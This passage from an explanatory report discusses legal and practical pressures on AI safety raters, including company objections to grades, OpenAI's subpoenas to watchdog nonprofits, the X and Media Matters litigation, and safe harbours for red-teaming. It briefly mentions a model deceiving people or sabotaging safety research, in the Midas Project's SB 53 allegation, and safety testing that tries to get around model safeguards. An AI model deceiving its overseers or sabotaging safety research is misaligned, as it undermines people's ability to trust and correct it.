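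Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch alone, so he can correct a mistake without anyone else's approval, but he has no colleague on the project to hear an appeal. According to the Future of Life Institute, the site was last updated on 15 September 2025. A rater that stops updating should date every grade so that readers don't mistake old findings for current ones.

A developer that disputes its score on Artificial Analysis's Safety Index can rerun the public evaluations but has to rely on Artificial Analysis to check the private one. If the developer has changed its model since it was scored, the new result applies to the new version and does not show that the old score was wrong.

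### Objections from the companies

Some objections are too vague to investigate. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told the *Guardian* that the ratings by the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI did not take into account all of the company's safety efforts. This may well have been true, since both raters rely mainly on what companies publish. But a rater cannot correct a finding until the company names the effort that was overlooked. The rater can reply by asking the company for a document and the indicator it applies to.

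One company that declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. The results weaken this judgement, because the three highest scores went to companies with the same kind of customer. Another company said its team was too busy. This is a fair complaint about the work a 100-question report takes, and a rater could respond by asking fewer questions.

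A developer of openly released models, such as Mistral, could object that the *AI Safety Index* penalises openness. One indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. A company that lets anyone download a model can do little to stop such retraining. Whether it should lose marks for this is a matter of judgement. Open release allows outsiders to study a model but also to remove its safeguards, and a rater may legitimately give more weight to the second effect if it explains why.

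However, openness cannot explain most of Mistral's result. Mistral failed five of the six domains, including governance, where the indicators have little to do with how a company releases its models. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, but in the domain containing the retraining indicator they both got a C− and Mistral got an F. Mistral would have a stronger case if it could point to a safety framework that the Institute had missed.

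Sometimes neither side can establish the facts. The Future of Life Institute's summary mentions a "reported link" between Anthropic and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system. He also said the use did not cross the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. The Institute includes his answer in its introduction, several pages after the summary. The answer to an allegation this serious should appear beside it, since many readers will see only the summary.

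### The allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53

The most serious dispute came from outside the indexes. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had treated the model as having high cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

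OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from its tests and the judgement of its internal experts that this model could not. The Midas Project doubted the evidence about autonomy and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous wording before releasing the model.

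OpenAI's defence depended on what the framework required, not on the factual question of whether the company had put the safeguards in place. Readers can judge what the framework required from its wording. The model's capacity for autonomous work is also a question of fact, but OpenAI holds much of the evidence. Whether all this amounts to a violation is a legal question, and only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

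A rater could report the dispute without deciding the legal question by quoting the clause, stating which safeguards OpenAI had not applied, and printing the company's interpretation next to its own. The claim "OpenAI broke the law" would be much harder to defend, because it presents a disputed reading of the framework and an untested reading of the statute as fact.

If companies can escape a finding by calling a promise ambiguous after they break it, they will have less reason to keep their promises. Raters can reduce this problem by asking about unclear clauses when a company first publishes its framework. The company's written answer would then show what it had promised before it had a model to release.

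## 2023 to 2026: lawsuits, subpoenas and other legal pressure on raters

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is known to have sued a safety rater for defamation over a grade, and no court appears to have applied defamation law to an AI safety rating. Companies may have sent private warnings, which neither side has much reason to publish.

The nearest equivalent is a suit against NewsGuard, a company that scores news websites for reliability. Consortium News, an online outlet, sued over NewsGuard's statements about it. A federal judge in New York dismissed the case, ruling that the outlet had not shown that any of the statements were false. *Consortium News' Suit Against NewsGuard & the USG* (Lauria, 2025) reports that the outlet then paid NewsGuard's legal fees of $65,000.

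### OpenAI's subpoenas

Organisations that watch AI companies have instead faced demands for their documents. In 2025 OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to stop its conversion into a for-profit company. A party to an American lawsuit can issue subpoenas, legal orders to produce evidence, to people outside the case. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas.

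They included the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the *AI Safety Index*, the Midas Project, which later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and Encode, which had worked on that law. According to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a report for The Verge, OpenAI wanted far more than evidence of links to Musk:

- From the Midas Project, it demanded the name of every funder, with dates and amounts, and all documents about OpenAI's governance and structure. The Decoder adds that it also asked for the group's communications with journalists.
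- From Encode, it demanded all documents about SB 53 or the law's potential effect on OpenAI.
- From Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, it reportedly demanded all documents about two other California bills, one of which might have blocked its conversion.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had filed a brief in the case opposing the conversion. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). He added that the other groups also seemed to oppose the conversion, so Musk might be backing them.

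OpenAI had reason to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015. Its grounds for suspecting the Midas Project were weaker. Futurism reports that Kwon was suspicious because the group had formed around the time Musk sued. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, replied that it was 19 months old and had never spoken with Musk or taken his money. That puts its founding close to Musk's first suit, in February 2024, but the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Johnston told Field that OpenAI could have looked up the group's tax filing, which showed income of less than $75,000 the previous year.

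Neither explanation accounts for the demands about legislation. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that even Musk's funding seemed barely relevant to the lawsuit. He added that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

A judge had allowed OpenAI to seek evidence about Musk's attempts to acquire the company, but said in August 2025 that the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was trying to obtain. Johnston's lawyers told him he did not have to produce everything, and he had avoided doing so as of Field's October article. Zvi reports in *OpenAI #15* that Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said Encode had objected and OpenAI had never replied.

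The lawsuit went to trial in 2026. On 18 May a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Unless he wins a new trial, OpenAI no longer has a use for the documents it demanded.

After the subpoenas, Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer refused. At least one told him that the dispute between OpenAI and Musk was the reason. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free. Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

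### Why anti-SLAPP laws do not stop a subpoena

Anti-SLAPP laws help a defendant get a weak claim dismissed early. OpenAI had made no claim against Encode or the Midas Project, so the two groups had nothing to ask a judge to dismiss. Washington, D.C. has a special procedure for blocking subpoenas, but only those that seek an anonymous speaker's identity.

Subpoena recipients have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence-gathering. In federal cases, lawyers can issue a subpoena without asking a judge. The recipient can object in writing, normally within 14 days, and then does not have to hand over the disputed documents unless the other side obtains a court order. The judge must protect a recipient who is not a party to the case from significant expense, and can penalise a party that imposes an undue burden. After Encode objected, OpenAI therefore had to persuade a judge or drop the matter.

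A rater can also claim two kinds of privilege. In *Shoen v. Shoen* (1993), the Ninth Circuit held that an investigative book author could claim a journalist's protection for confidential material because he had gathered it to inform the public. A rater that investigates companies for a published index could make the same argument. A court can still order disclosure if the material is clearly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the same court protected a campaign's internal messages because disclosure would discourage people from taking part in politics. Encode could have cited this ruling to protect its work on SB 53.

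But a small rater has to find a lawyer within two weeks, before any judge has considered whether the demand is fair. It may also hold sensitive material. The Midas Project's report on OpenAI drew on confidential conversations with former employees, and the Future of Life Institute promises to keep its reviewers' individual grades private. Until a rater expects litigation, it can lawfully delete interview notes on a routine schedule, but deleting them also removes evidence that it was careful. It would be safer to promise sources confidentiality only as far as the law allows.

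### When a company sues over how the data was gathered

In July 2023 X, the social network Musk had bought the year before, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech and misinformation on the site. X alleged that the researchers had broken its terms of service by scraping posts (collecting them with software) and had used another organisation's login to reach a database of posts. It sought compensation for the advertising it lost after the reports appeared. Because X did not claim defamation, it did not have to prove that any of the reports were false.

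Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that the case "is about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). The advertisers had left because of what they read, not how the researchers had collected the posts, so Breyer would not let X recover the resulting losses through a contract claim without meeting the requirements of a defamation case. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had filed a brief in the case, had warned that companies could otherwise use contract claims to punish criticism.

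X appealed. At a hearing in autumn 2026, Ninth Circuit judges seemed sceptical of its case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned the claim for damages, and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. No ruling had been reported by early December.

An older case involved the same distinction. In 1992 two ABC reporters lied on job applications to get work at the supermarket chain Food Lion and secretly filmed how it handled food. Food Lion sued over the deception but not for defamation, and a jury awarded it more than $5.5 million. In 1999 a federal appeals court left it with $2, made up of $1 for trespass and $1 for disloyalty to an employer. The court held that Food Lion could not recover damages for the broadcast's effect on its reputation without meeting the standard in *Sullivan*.

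Despite these rulings, a company can still claim for damage caused by the way a rater collects evidence, such as overloaded servers. It can also try to set damages in advance in its terms of use. Since late 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond a daily limit. If courts enforce such clauses, a company may not have to prove any loss. An AI developer could set similar damages for automated testing.

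### When a company sues over what was said

Media Matters, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the American media, reported on 16 November 2023 that advertisements for Apple, IBM and other large companies had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Apple and IBM paused their advertising. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X sued Media Matters in federal court in Texas four days after the article. X companies later sued it in Ireland and Singapore.

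The Online Citizen's *Singapore High Court stays X subsidiary's defamation suit against Media Matters* (2026) reports X's claims about how Media Matters obtained the results. X says Media Matters staff used an account that followed only 30 users, all of them either known for extreme posts or major advertisers, while an active user follows 219 on average. It says the staff also refreshed the page until it showed 13 to 15 times as many advertisements per hour as an average user sees. Media Matters did not dispute this before the Singapore judge.

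The advertisements had appeared beside the posts, but readers might think that ordinary users saw the same thing. In June 2026 the Singapore judge found it arguable, without making a final decision, that the article was false and malicious for that reason. She also found no evidence that anyone had read the article in Singapore, and she halted the case because Texas was the better place to hear it.

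An AI safety tester could create the same misunderstanding. If it finds a dangerous answer only after 500 attempts with specially written prompts, it should publish that number beside the answer, so that it can report a serious weakness without implying that ordinary users encounter it every day.

The Texas trial is due to start on 29 March 2027, more than three years after the article. The two sides had disclosed over 400,000 documents by June 2026. In April 2026 a judge ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). Media Matters had also asked American courts to stop X from suing it abroad, but the Ninth Circuit ruled in December 2025 that it had waited too long. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reported that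 Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the litigation.

### When the government investigates

On the day X sued Media Matters, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, opened an investigation into whether the group had broken the state's consumer-protection law. He demanded documents from the group, which he called a "radical anti-free speech organization". In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that stopped him from enforcing the demand while the case continued.

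In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also sent demands to Media Matters and NewsGuard. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suspected that such groups had helped advertisers organise boycotts of conservative media, possibly in breach of competition law. The FTC asked Media Matters for material on its finances, newsgathering and editorial decisions, according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. A judge blocked that demand in August, finding that it was probably retaliation for Media Matters' article about X. In October the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the judge's order (*Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, 2025).

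The FTC settled with Media Matters in May 2026. By the group's own account (Media Matters, 2026), the agency withdrew its demand, promised never to issue a similar one and stated in writing that the group was not the target of any investigation. The Supreme Court had just ruled for an anti-abortion pregnancy centre in another subpoena dispute. Dreid (2026) reports in *Media Matters Says Justices' New Ruling Secures Its FTC Win* that Media Matters argued the ruling supported its right to challenge the FTC's demand before the agency tried to enforce it.

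NewsGuard first tried to cooperate with the FTC. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard produced more than 41,000 pages and held at least ten working sessions with the agency, which kept asking for more. The FTC also wanted to know every outlet NewsGuard had rated since 2018. NewsGuard sued in February 2026. The FTC dropped the demand in April, saying that a settlement with three large advertising companies had made it unnecessary.

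That settlement prevents the companies from using views about the accuracy of reporting, or about journalistic standards, to direct a client's spending unless the client explicitly asks. An earlier FTC order placed a nearly identical condition on Omnicom, another advertising group. NewsGuard says the FTC is preventing it from selling its ratings to agencies. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026) links the FTC's campaign to the conservative broadcaster's displeasure with its NewsGuard score. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's conditions for now because NewsGuard had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm in October, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

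NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) begins with the point that the First Amendment binds governments. A rater can therefore sue an agency for retaliation, but it has no such claim against a private company that sends a subpoena. Even against an agency, legal protection can be slow. Media Matters needed almost a year to end the FTC's demand, and NewsGuard had already produced tens of thousands of pages when the agency dropped its demand to NewsGuard. Restrictions on a rater's customers are also harder to challenge than a demand for its files. An AI rater that depends on one group of buyers, such as insurers, would be vulnerable to such restrictions.

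### Getting a weak suit dismissed early

Suppose Tarnwick AI, the invented developer, sues a rater in a California state court for writing that it had published no safety framework. California's anti-SLAPP statute, passed in 1992, lets the rater file a special motion to dismiss. The rater first has to show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue, which should be easy. Tarnwick then has to produce enough evidence to win if a jury believed it, including evidence of actual malice if Tarnwick is a public figure. Demands for the rater's documents normally stop while the motion is pending. If Tarnwick fails, it pays the rater's legal fees.

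If Tarnwick and the rater are based in different states, Tarnwick can usually sue in federal court instead, where anti-SLAPP protection depends on the region. Federal courts in California apply the state's anti-SLAPP statute, but if the rater disputes the facts, they let the company gather evidence before ruling. In *Gopher Media v. Melone* (2025), the Ninth Circuit ended the right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case under the statute. The federal appeals courts that cover New York and Texas have refused to apply state anti-SLAPP procedures.

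X's two cases show the difference. In California, Breyer used the anti-SLAPP statute to strike out X's state-law claims within eight months. Texas has an anti-SLAPP law too, but Media Matters could not use it in federal court. The claims also differed, so the statute is not the only reason the cases went differently.

| | What a rater gains | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| California statute, 1992 | Early dismissal, a pause in document demands, and legal fees | Weaker in federal court. Does not cover federal claims, such as those under computer-misuse law. |
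| Uniform Public Expression Protection Act, a model law of 2020 | Similar protection in the dozen or more states that have adopted it | Federal judges can refuse to apply it, and other states offer less or nothing |
| EU directive of 2024, due in national law by 7 May 2026 | Early dismissal of "manifestly unfounded" claims, and costs. EU courts can refuse to enforce abusive judgments from outside the Union. | Covers only disputes with a cross-border element. A claim with some merit can continue. |
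| English law since 2013 | A company must show serious financial loss. Defences for honest opinion and for publication in the public interest. | The rater must prove its defence, and a defence can be expensive. The early-dismissal rules Parliament passed in 2023 cover only speech about economic crime. |

The cross-border condition could matter to SaferAI, which is based in France. If OpenAI sued it there, the directive would apply. If Mistral, a French developer, sued, SaferAI might have to show that the dispute also concerned another country, for example because the rating was relevant to readers across Europe. France could extend the rules to domestic cases, since the directive only sets a minimum.

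English defamation law is unusual in giving privilege to statements on scientific matters in peer-reviewed journals, unless the writer acted with malice. The journal version of the first transparency index might qualify, but a grade on a website would not.

### Testing a model without permission

A rater can work from public documents without the developer's permission, but testing a model requires an account, and the developer's terms usually forbid attempts to get around the model's safeguards or obtain harmful answers. Artificial Analysis, for example, has to send harmful requests to produce its Safety Index. A developer that disliked its score could close the account or threaten to sue for breach of contract.

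American computer-misuse law is less of a threat than it was. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone entitled to information on a computer does not break one of the Act's main provisions merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing under the Act, and testing for biased or deceptive answers may not count as security research.

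In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to close those researchers' accounts, which could stop them from finishing a test even if they were safe from a lawsuit. An independent body could review suspensions, or the company could let universities and other trusted organisations decide who gets access.

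Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. According to the proposal, OpenAI saw an early draft and then extended its existing promise for security researchers to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, though the scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. These promises mostly concern legal action, and guaranteed access and independent review of suspensions are much rarer.

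Even a good safe harbour protects a rater only partly. It covers the test but not necessarily the grade based on it, and some programmes require researchers to keep their findings private. If the company decides who acted in good faith, it can withdraw protection from researchers whose findings embarrass it. A rater should read the terms before testing, keep a copy of the version in force and ask for written permission to publish the results.

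### People inside the company

Employees can tell a rater things that no public document contains, but they risk their jobs by doing so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides' accounts.

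The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, although talking to METR was part of the job. All three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both sides could be partly right, since an employee whose job is to speak to an evaluator can still share something the company has restricted. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the rules to judge. Either way, employees elsewhere may now be less willing to answer an evaluator's questions.

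SB 53 bars large developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Raters and outside evaluators are not among the recipients the law lists. Before accepting documents about such matters, a rater should tell the source about this limit and suggest independent legal advice. A company could reduce the uncertainty by stating in writing what its staff may tell an evaluator and who settles disagreements.

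### Paying for a defence

The right to recover legal fees does not help a rater that runs out of money before it is repaid. Consortium News paid NewsGuard $65,000 in a case that ended without a trial, and that sum is close to the Midas Project's annual income. A nonprofit of that size could have to withdraw a correct finding about a company because it could not afford to defend it.

Media liability insurance can pay for lawyers and damages. Policies usually cover claims made while they are in force and exclude disputes the buyer knew about beforehand. Some do not cover subpoenas, because nobody has made a claim against the insured. Johnston's experience suggests that a rater should buy insurance before its first controversial report and check that the policy covers demands for documents. It should also check whether the insurer can settle a case by agreeing to a retraction, because retracting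 a true statement would mislead readers as much as publishing a false grade.

Charities that defend free speech fill some of the gap. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression represents NewsGuard, and the Washington Litigation Group represented Media Matters. Reporters Shield, founded in 2023, defends organisations that publish investigations and pay it an annual membership fee. But legal charities choose their cases and may prefer a high-profile case against the government to a routine dispute over a subpoena. Several AI raters could pay into a shared defence fund. If companies they grade also contributed, those companies should have no say in which cases the fund supports.

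### Would strong protection shelter careless raters?

A company that a rater has wronged may need the rater's internal messages to prove actual malice. Anti-SLAPP laws usually stop the company from demanding those messages until it has shown that its case has some merit. The company may therefore lose, and pay the rater's legal fees, because it couldn't get the evidence it needed from the rater's files. If Media Matters had been able to use such a law in Texas, X might never have questioned Media Matters staff about the test account.

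This is a serious objection to complete immunity. It is weaker against early dismissal, because the court still looks at the evidence. Judges in California can allow a company to request specific documents if it shows good cause. A developer can also often use its own records to prove that a statement was false, and can prove what the rater knew by producing the email in which it sent the rater the correct document.

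In the rough numerical example given earlier, the incentive to keep a promise halved when fear of lawsuits silenced half of all adverse findings. Immunity from lawsuits could make raters careless, but carelessness alone would do as much damage only if it raised false alarms from 30% to 55%. The real threshold is probably lower, because readers would stop trusting a rater that was wrong so often.

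In Texas, Washington and North Dakota, which have versions of a 1993 model law, a publisher that promptly corrects a false statement about a company generally owes only the financial loss the company can prove. California has a similar rule, but it covers only broadcasters and daily or weekly news publications, so an annual safety index would probably not qualify. Extending such rules to raters would answer much of the objection. A rater that checked a dated document and corrected the grade would face smaller damages than one that ignored it, so it would have less to fear from admitting the mistake.
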